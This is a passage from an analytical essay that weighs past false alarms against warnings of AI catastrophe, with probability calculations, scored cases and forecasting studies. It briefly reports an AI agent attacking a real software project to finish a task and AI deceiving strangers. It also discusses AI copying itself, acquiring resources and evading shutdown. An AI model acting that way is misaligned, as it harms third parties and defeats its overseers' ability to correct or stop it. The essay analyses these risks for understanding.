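The same method applies to the example of twenty failed warnings. If each resembles the AI warning closely enough to count as half a case, the twenty count as ten. Someone who started with a moderately held expectation of 5 percent would then lower it to 3.3 percent, not the 2.5 percent that twenty full cases would justify. If each counts as a quarter of a case, she would lower it to 4 percent, and if they count for nothing, she should stay at 5 percent. She should adjust for related warnings before applying these weights. If the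 twenty are worth only three independent warnings, for example, half weight reduces them to one and a half cases.

Nobody can measure these fractions, and choosing one for a whole warning hides the reason for the choice. Breaking the danger into steps and asking which old cases bear on each is usually clearer. For people to lose control of AI, systems must become capable enough, they must act in seriously unintended ways, and people must fail to contain them. Drexler's grey goo is a reminder that technologies often don't arrive on schedule, and Y2K shows how well people can cope with a fault once they know about it. Neither case bears on whether an AI system will deceive a stranger to finish a task, and the tests on AI systems are far better evidence about that.

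Suppose, for illustration, that sufficiently capable systems are certain to arrive, and that people had contained 19 of 20 earlier dangers that proved real. Laplace's rule then gives a 2 in 22 chance, or about 9 percent, that they would fail to contain the next one. A reader who thought it 50 percent likely that powerful systems would act in seriously unintended ways would put the overall risk at about 4.5 percent. If the 2026 incidents led her to raise that 50 percent to 90 percent, the overall risk would rise to about 8 percent. Further evidence of bad behaviour could not raise it above about 9 percent.

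That ceiling depends on giving the old record of containment full weight. A system that tries to get around the people repairing it may be harder to contain than faulty date fields, which could not do so. If the reader therefore counts each of the twenty old cases as half a case, the chance of failing to contain the danger rises to 12.5 percent and the overall risk to about 11 percent. If she ignored the old cases altogether, Laplace's rule would put her back at an even chance of failure and an overall risk of 45 percent, but discarding evidence is a weak basis for so high an estimate.

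## Checking earlier warnings about AI itself

Earlier warnings about AI are the past warnings most like today's AI warnings. They concern the same kind of machine, and some come from the same people, so using them as evidence doesn't require comparing AI to a different technology, such as trains. Like the night alarms in the smoke alarm example, they are more relevant than the full set of past warnings, but there are far fewer of them.

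This reference class is also very young. Wiener wrote about learning machines in 1960 and I. J. Good about self-improving ones a few years later, but for decades machines were too weak to test either warning. Nearly all the disputed cases date from 2019 or later, and most of the severe warnings have no deadline or one that is still years away.

Critics often treat different kinds of statement as if they were all forecasts of disaster:

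- A prediction of harm: somebody states that a harm will happen, or gives the chance that it will.
- A precaution: a developer delays or limits something in case it does harm.
- A call for regulation: somebody wants governments or companies to restrict a technology.

Only a prediction can turn out false. A family that installs a smoke detector hasn't forecast a fire, and isn't wrong if the house never burns down. A precaution can still waste money, and a regulation can still be a bad idea, but to show this, a critic has to compare its drawbacks with the danger as people could have judged it at the time.

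### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists ways people might misuse such systems: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI gave no probability or date. It called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. The words "too dangerous" aren't in the announcement, although people now remember GPT-2 as the model that was too dangerous to release. The announcement also doesn't suggest that GPT-2 could escape human control.

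OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was only 8 percent of the full size and the next was about a quarter. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse or a research partner's findings changed its mind. It released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

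The partners' findings were mixed. People gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, so withholding the full model was achieving little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

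The lack of misuse up to November can't show that the delay was unnecessary, because the full model wasn't public yet. The seven years since then are better evidence, because anyone has been able to download GPT-2 and nobody seems to have traced a serious harm to it. The precaution was probably unnecessary for this model. The general concern has held up better, since criminals and propagandists now use more capable models for the purposes OpenAI listed.

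A sceptic can therefore fairly cite GPT-2 as a case of excessive caution. It is much weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda. The warning fails the control test for inclusion and probably the scale test.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The leading laboratories did not pause, and systems far more powerful than GPT-4 followed without a catastrophe.

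The letter called for action but did not forecast when a disaster would happen, so there is no prediction to score. That doesn't fully excuse the signatories, because people who want something to stop immediately presumably think the near-term danger is more than negligible. But they may not think it is large. If a six-month pause does little harm compared with losing control of AI, a 1 percent chance of disaster could be enough to justify it, and 99 times out of 100 that disaster would not happen. A fairer complaint is that the signatories didn't say how likely they thought it was.

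A shorter and more severe statement followed two months later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes its single sentence, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. They gave no probability or date either. They assumed that the risk is real, and nothing since 2023 has settled whether it is, so the warning is unresolved.

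### Mythos and the weaknesses in cryptography

The two main cases of 2026 are easier to check, because the companies were making claims about what their models could already do.

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. This evidence supports at least half of Anthropic's claim.

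On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). A sceptic might question how dangerous Mythos was, since the public got something similar two months later. The delay gave defenders a head start, but nobody seems to have measured how many attacks it prevented, so Anthropic can't yet claim to have averted harm.

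The decisions about GPT-2 and Mythos also involved some of the same people. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the 2019 GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. A sceptic could see the same people raising the same alarm about each new product. The three could answer that they had practised on a weak model before they needed the procedure for a strong one. OpenAI did describe the GPT-2 release as a test case for developers of future powerful models.

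The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended.

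Most outsiders can't check any of this because the methods are secret. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). The agency also saw no immediate threat. So the warning that a weakness exists was correct, but whether it will cause any harm is not yet known.

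This case could easily end up looking like Y2K. Engineers may replace the weak algorithms in time, so that nothing dramatic happens and people later call the episode a panic. Scoring it fairly will require knowing which algorithms were weak and whether organisations that switched late suffered attacks that earlier switchers avoided.

### Looking for a prediction that failed

At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because new systems keep coming out without the world ending. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who is worried about AI, then looked for the failed predictions behind this complaint.

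The writer first checked five published accusations, including Roose's, and found that none of them cited a specific prediction. The next step was an open request on Twitter for examples. To count, a prediction had to be specific and had to have already proved false. Nobody supplied one, but there were a few doubtful cases:

- The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations as a possible threat to humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted strict controls on them. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, with no disaster. This was a proposal for regulation, though the writer thought the limit was a mistake.
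- StopAI, a protest group, was accused of having claimed that every model above 10^23 calculations risked causing extinction, and of later deleting the claim from its website. The writer couldn't verify this but thought it the most straightforward example of crying wolf.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn about AI, argues that an AI could improve itself and take over at almost any point, and refuses to say when. The writer couldn't decide whether this was to his credit or an evasion.

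Some people also accuse Hinton of raising false alarms. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

The writer admits that the search was biased. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly shared the same worries. The writer also concedes that the standard was high. A sceptic would probably object that it excludes exactly the vague warnings that sceptics complain about. If few people have made dated predictions of catastrophe, it isn't very impressive that none has failed.

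Still, the accusers could easily have won the argument but didn't. The writer also set a deadline, which most people who give such warnings avoid, and agreed that it would be fair to say the AI safety movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not arrive within ten years, by about the start of 2035.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's 10 percent

The accusation returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms the resignation and reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

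Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade", a figure also reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both men's posts, along with one from a colleague, Samuel Marks, who thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Many people, including Mueller, have since cited Hubinger's figure as 10 percent, omitting "more than".

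Coxon mostly reported what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they believe it. Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave both. Hubinger's is therefore the only one of these warnings that can be scored as a numerical forecast of catastrophe.

| Warning | Kind | Probability | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Precaution | None | None | No serious harm traced to GPT-2 |
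| Pause letter (2023) | Call for regulation | None | None | No pause and no catastrophe |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Call for regulation | None | None | Unresolved |
| Mythos (April 2026) | Precaution | Not a forecast | Not a forecast | Ability partly confirmed, harm prevented unknown |
| Coxon (September 2026) | Prediction | None | End of the decade | Unresolved |
| Hubinger (September 2026) | Prediction | More than 10% | September 2036 | Unresolved |
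| Cryptography (December 2026) | Precaution | Not a forecast | Not a forecast | Weakness confirmed, harm unresolved |

The critics disagree with this scoring. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) says that technology companies have warned for years of job losses, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and that "none of that has come to pass". As an example of a supposedly imminent risk, he links to a news story about the 2023 extinction statement, but its signatories did not say that anything was imminent.

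Jones also lists promises that failed. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. These failures are good reasons to doubt technology executives' predictions about what their products will soon do, and some warnings about AI depend on such predictions. But Gates and Musk were too optimistic, so their mistakes are weak evidence against people who expect a disaster.

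Jones has a stronger case when he complains that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for evidence. Hubinger didn't explain in his post where his figure came from. But Jones goes too far in saying that there is no evidence that AI could improve itself. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. This is some evidence, though it falls short of an AI rebuilding itself without people. Jones accepts that rogue AI poses serious risks to infrastructure and could build biological weapons, but his main complaint is that exaggeration makes people stop listening.

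Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, claims more broadly that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Testing this would require counting their predictions of progress and of harm separately, because someone who is wrong about when a system will arrive may still be right about what it will do.

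### Is alarm good advertising?

Critics also suspect that frightening people is a way to sell AI. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who study language processing. Some of them thought OpenAI had no reason to hold back the model except to attract media attention.

By 2026 much more money was at stake. Pitcher thinks that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry announces that it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. VandeHei and Allen report another version of the charge, that the companies want regulations only the largest firms could afford to follow.

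The motive is plausible, but it doesn't fit Coxon very well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He does still own shares in OpenAI, which presumably also benefits if talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful, and he became famous overnight. Even so, giving up shares in one of the fastest-growing companies in history counts against the idea that he was trying to promote it.

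Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, so the charge is harder to rule out for them. But Hubinger added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and a marketing department would be unlikely to approve that statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Hubinger is responsible for the work being described.

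If the warnings are advertising, people at AI companies should express more fear in public than in private. Coxon claims the reverse, that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express more fear in private. VandeHei and Allen talked with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". This is some evidence of sincerity, though talking to a journalist isn't quite private.

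The AI industry may have amplified the story of extinction, but it didn't invent it. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed this story on everyone else, helped by old tales about intelligent machines. But he also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave regular warnings, and neither was selling AI. Wiener was warning about learning machines decades before the present companies existed.

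A claim that brings a company publicity can also be true. Anthropic and OpenAI surely benefit when people hear that their models can find weaknesses in cryptography, and the weaknesses are real. Checking the claim, as Epoch AI did for Mythos, is more informative than guessing why the company made it.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose that Hubinger meant exactly 10 percent and that the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk h then has to satisfy

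(1 − h)^10 = 0.9

which makes h about 1.05 percent. Humanity therefore has a 98.95 percent chance of getting through any one year if he is right, and a 100 percent chance if AI can't cause extinction at all. Someone who begins by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after one quiet year, lower her confidence in his estimate from 50 percent to 49.7 percent (0.9895 ÷ 1.9895).

The table repeats the calculation for more alarming forecasts and for longer periods.

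| Forecast for the decade | Yearly risk | Confidence after 1 quiet year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 48.3% | 44.8% | 41.4% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 44.3% | 33.4% | 24.0% | 9.1% |

Hubinger risks little of his reputation by estimating 10 percent, whereas someone who said 90 percent would risk a lot. If his estimate is right, about 284 years would have to pass without a catastrophe before the chance of surviving that long fell below 5 percent. Three such years would therefore give critics in 2029 almost no evidence that he was wrong, and give admirers almost none that he was sensible to say only 10 percent.

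If Hubinger says in 2029 that the risk over the next ten years is still 10 percent, he would be consistent as long as he assumes a constant yearly risk, though people will probably accuse him of moving the date. That constant risk implies a total risk of about 27 percent over thirty years, so a rolling forecast of this kind is more pessimistic than it sounds.

The risk probably isn't constant over the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low, so he presumably expects most of the danger later. Early safety would then be weak evidence about later danger, as with the doctor and the experimental drug. If only one of the ten percentage points falls in the first three years, three years without a catastrophe should lower confidence in his estimate to 49.7 percent, instead of the 49.2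 percent that constant risk would imply.

The best way to address Mueller's complaint about such forecasts is to ask forecasters what should happen sooner if they are right. Coxon has already made one such prediction, that systems will soon be able to "hack anything". Three months later, AI had found new weaknesses in working cryptography, but the Financial Times reported that these do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026). People should be able to tell within a few years whether this prediction was right.

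## Reaching an estimate and deciding whether to act

The corrections for dependence, resemblance and double counting can now go into one calculation. Its inputs, including the twenty failed warnings, are made up, so the results illustrate a method and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

A reader might expect 5 percent of severe expert warnings about technology to come true, and hold this view as firmly as if it rested on twenty cases. Seeing twenty independent and fairly chosen warnings that did not come true would lower her estimate to 2.5 percent. If those warnings overlap so much that they count as three, her estimate would fall only to about 4.3 percent.

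Next she adds evidence about AI other than the warnings, which are already counted in the 5 percent. She might use the July 2026 incident, in which an AI agent attacked a real software project to finish a task. Suppose she thinks such an incident was 90 percent likely if people are going to lose control of AI and 30 percent likely if they aren't. That is a likelihood ratio of three, so she multiplies her odds by three. The 2.5 percent is odds of 1 to 39, which become 3 to 39, or about 7 percent. The 4.3 percent is odds of 1 to 22, which become 3 to 22, or 12 percent.

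A sceptic might answer that early versions of any product misbehave, so the incident was equally likely whether or not AI stays under control. The likelihood ratio is then one, and the reader's estimate stays at 2.5 or 4.3 percent.

The columnist Tim Harford (2026) criticizes such figures in *The problem with P(doom)*, whose title uses the slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. If there are too many considerations to keep in your head, he asks, "why not just make up a number"? His complaint is fair when someone announces a number without explaining how they reached it, but showing the working at least lets readers see which of the made-up inputs is responsible for the answer.

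### Which input matters most

The table starts from the 12 percent result and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower setting | Result | Higher setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting expectation (5%) | 1% | 2.6% | 20% | 39% |
| Likelihood ratio of the evidence about AI (3) | 1 | 4.3% | 10 | 31% |
| How firmly she holds the starting expectation (like 20 cases) | Like 1 case | 3.7% | Like 200 cases | 13% |
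| Effective number of failed warnings (3) | 20 | 7.1% | 0 | 14% |

The number of failed warnings, which sceptics and their critics argue about most, affects the estimate least. Going from no failures to twenty only halves the odds, from 1 in 19 to 1 in 39, while raising the likelihood ratio from one to ten multiplies them by ten. Other ranges could be chosen, but anyone with moderate confidence in the starting expectation would need far more than twenty failures to change the odds tenfold.

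An exception is someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance that such warnings never come true. Their final estimate is 0.6 percent if the twenty failures are independent, and 11 percent if they count as only three independent failures. The list of past failures therefore matters most to people who already suspected that no technology can cause this kind of disaster.

The real record also provides less evidence than the imaginary one, because the past warnings most like those about AI are unresolved. A strict reader might therefore count no settled cases and use the 14 percent in the bottom row.

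The results vary much more when all the inputs change together. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent, counts all twenty failures in full and sees nothing alarming in the evidence ends at 0.5 percent. A pessimist who starts at 20 percent, counts none of the failures and uses a likelihood ratio of ten ends at 71 percent.

### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

Real forecasters disagree about as widely. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, spent eight weeks trying to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew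 the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

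| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate contributed little even to the small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take notice of AI. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

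Base rates explain part of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as theorized. One complained that the other side relied on theories "that will likely have little bearing on reality" and gave Y2K as the example. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics generally think the world is more resilient.

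Concerned participants replied that base rates are little help with a technology that could change so much. But they used a base rate too: less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. One of these participants lowered a forecast after learning more about how often this had happened. Both groups used history but disagreed about which past cases were relevant, a problem John Venn's doctor could also face with the patient bound for Madeira.

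Past false alarms can't account for most of the gap between 0.12 percent and 20 percent, though. The odds differ by a factor of about 200, but the twenty failures in the example change the odds by a factor of two.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median concerned participant 25 percent. A sceptic with the alias Flint said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. A concerned participant called Riley would have raised theirs from 30 to 35 percent. Both answers imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, much lower than the three in the worked example. The two therefore roughly agreed on how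 strong the evidence would be, though their initial forecasts were far apart.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued about who had the burden of proof. One suggested that worried people need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the worried side, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. That reader said such an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade people with good forecasting records.

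Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. They also chose participants for their disagreement, so the medians describe two opposing groups, and averaging them would not give the view of forecasters in general.

### Being right about progress and being right about risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a wide range of dangers, and by 2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the forecasters badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved on four tests of ability, and experts had given 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had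 thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent.

Assuming that the world changes slowly is a good default, although AI was an exception. The same people had expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change.

Later results mostly point the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about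 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had argued for fast progress beforehand, so he has some stake in the conclusion, but he also judges his own forecasts too slow. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, which fits the view that society changes more slowly than technology.

The errors varied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecasts were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

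When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as experts did, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters expected AI to matter about as much as credit cards, but by spring 2026 the largest group expected an effect closer to that of electricity.

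The data don't support the inference that people who were right about AI progress are also right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. This isn't very surprising given the disagreement between the two camps of 2023. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, but they differed on whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Having accurately predicted AI's scores on mathematics tests is little evidence that someone is right about any of these questions.

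Still, the two are connected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts a panel of experts made in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The panel thought this five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who accepts the panel's figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 75 percent should raise the chance of catastrophe from 4 to 8 percent. Underestimating progress is therefore a reason to revise a low estimate of risk upwards, but in this case the estimate only doubles.

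| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The bottom row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which put the question to four leading AI models in September. In July an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. But nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so neither an AI model's record nor a person's shows how accurate they are that far ahead. The four models' forecasts may also not be independent, since AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. None of these figures is comparable with the 0.12 and 20 percent from 2023, because these include disasters that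 kill only a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion survivors.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Nobody has to settle on one of these probabilities before deciding what to do. Suppose a harm would cause a loss L and has a probability p. A precaution costs C and lowers the probability by d. Without the precaution, the average loss is pL. With it, the average cost is C + (p − d)L. The precaution is worth taking if

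C + (p − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

d > C/L

In words, the probability of harm that the precaution removes has to be greater than its cost divided by the loss.

Suppose a company could spend $50 million on extra tests before releasing an AI system, and the accident it fears would do $100 billion of damage. C/L is then 0.05 percent. If the tests would halve the risk, they are worth the money whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, they would save $500 million on average, ten times their cost. The tests are therefore worth paying for at the sceptic's estimate of 0.5 percent, as well as at the other two readers' estimates of 7 and 12 percent.

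Suppose the company could instead delay the release for a year at a cost of $20 billion, so that C/L is 20 percent. Neither reader should agree to the delay, even if it were certain to prevent the accident, because both put the risk below 20 percent. For a precaution that removed the whole risk, the difference between 7 and 12 percent would affect the decision only if the precaution cost between $7 billion and $12 billion.

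Much of the argument about past false alarms is therefore irrelevant to precautions with small downsides and very relevant to those with large downsides. Even if warnings about AI are probably wrong, that is not enough reason to skip the tests. The possibility that AI might be catastrophic is not enough to justify a long pause, because the case for a pause also depends on how much risk it would remove.

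C and L are easy to get wrong. C has to include the benefits people lose while waiting, as they did when regulators delayed food irradiation. And the company would bear all of C but might bear only a small part of L, since most of the damage would fall on other people. So a precaution can be worthwhile for everyone else even when it isn't for the company, which is the usual argument for regulation.

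Several of the sceptics of 2023 had already separated how likely they thought a catastrophe was from what to do about it. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both are "too damn high". By the rule, this is true of precautions that are worth taking even at 1 percent, but not of more burdensome ones.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

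If L is large enough, C/L becomes so small that almost any probability exceeds it, so somebody could use the rule to demand any sacrifice by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

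One reply is that the rule requires an estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk, and for far-fetched dangers nobody can say whether a given action would lower the risk or raise it. A ban on AI research might prevent a disaster, or it might move the research to a country that takes less care. If the two chances are equally tiny and equally unsupported, they cancel out. Another problem is that people can imagine countless catastrophes and can't guard against them all, so they have to favour those with some evidence behind them.

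These replies don't fully solve the problem, but the main estimates for AI are not that small. Even the sceptics' 0.12 percent is about 1 in 800, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less than 1 percent likely in any year. The objection is stronger against precautions that would barely reduce the risk. If a proposal would remove only a billionth of the risk, the case for it depends almost entirely on the size of the loss, however probable the disaster is.

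### What tornado warnings show about crying wolf

Giving a warning can itself be a precaution, but it may lead people to ignore the next one. Meteorologists have studied this cry-wolf effect because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurred. A warning can count as a false alarm in this sense even if there was a real danger of a tornado.

In a 2009 paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the effect in casualty figures. They compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for other differences between them, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent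 more injuries. These are large effects, but casualty figures don't show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves after a warning. But a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict what its residents thought the share was, so it isn't clear how the false alarms influenced them. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, using four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took shelter. Residents who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

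In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads to prevent ice. They received advice, and the rate of false alarms varied between groups. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions. This is some support for attaching odds to warnings about AI, although drivers can check a forecast of ice the next morning, and warnings about AI may take much longer to check.

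The studies suggest that false alarms may make people less careful, but not reliably. How people respond to warnings is a separate question from whether the next one is true. The share of past warnings that were false is evidence about the next one, but it still leaves about a one in four chance of a tornado, which is easily enough to justify spending a few minutes in the basement.

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* complains that exaggerated talk of extinction will make people stop listening. This is likewise a claim about how audiences react, and it could be correct even if the danger from AI is real. The exaggeration would do the most harm in that case.
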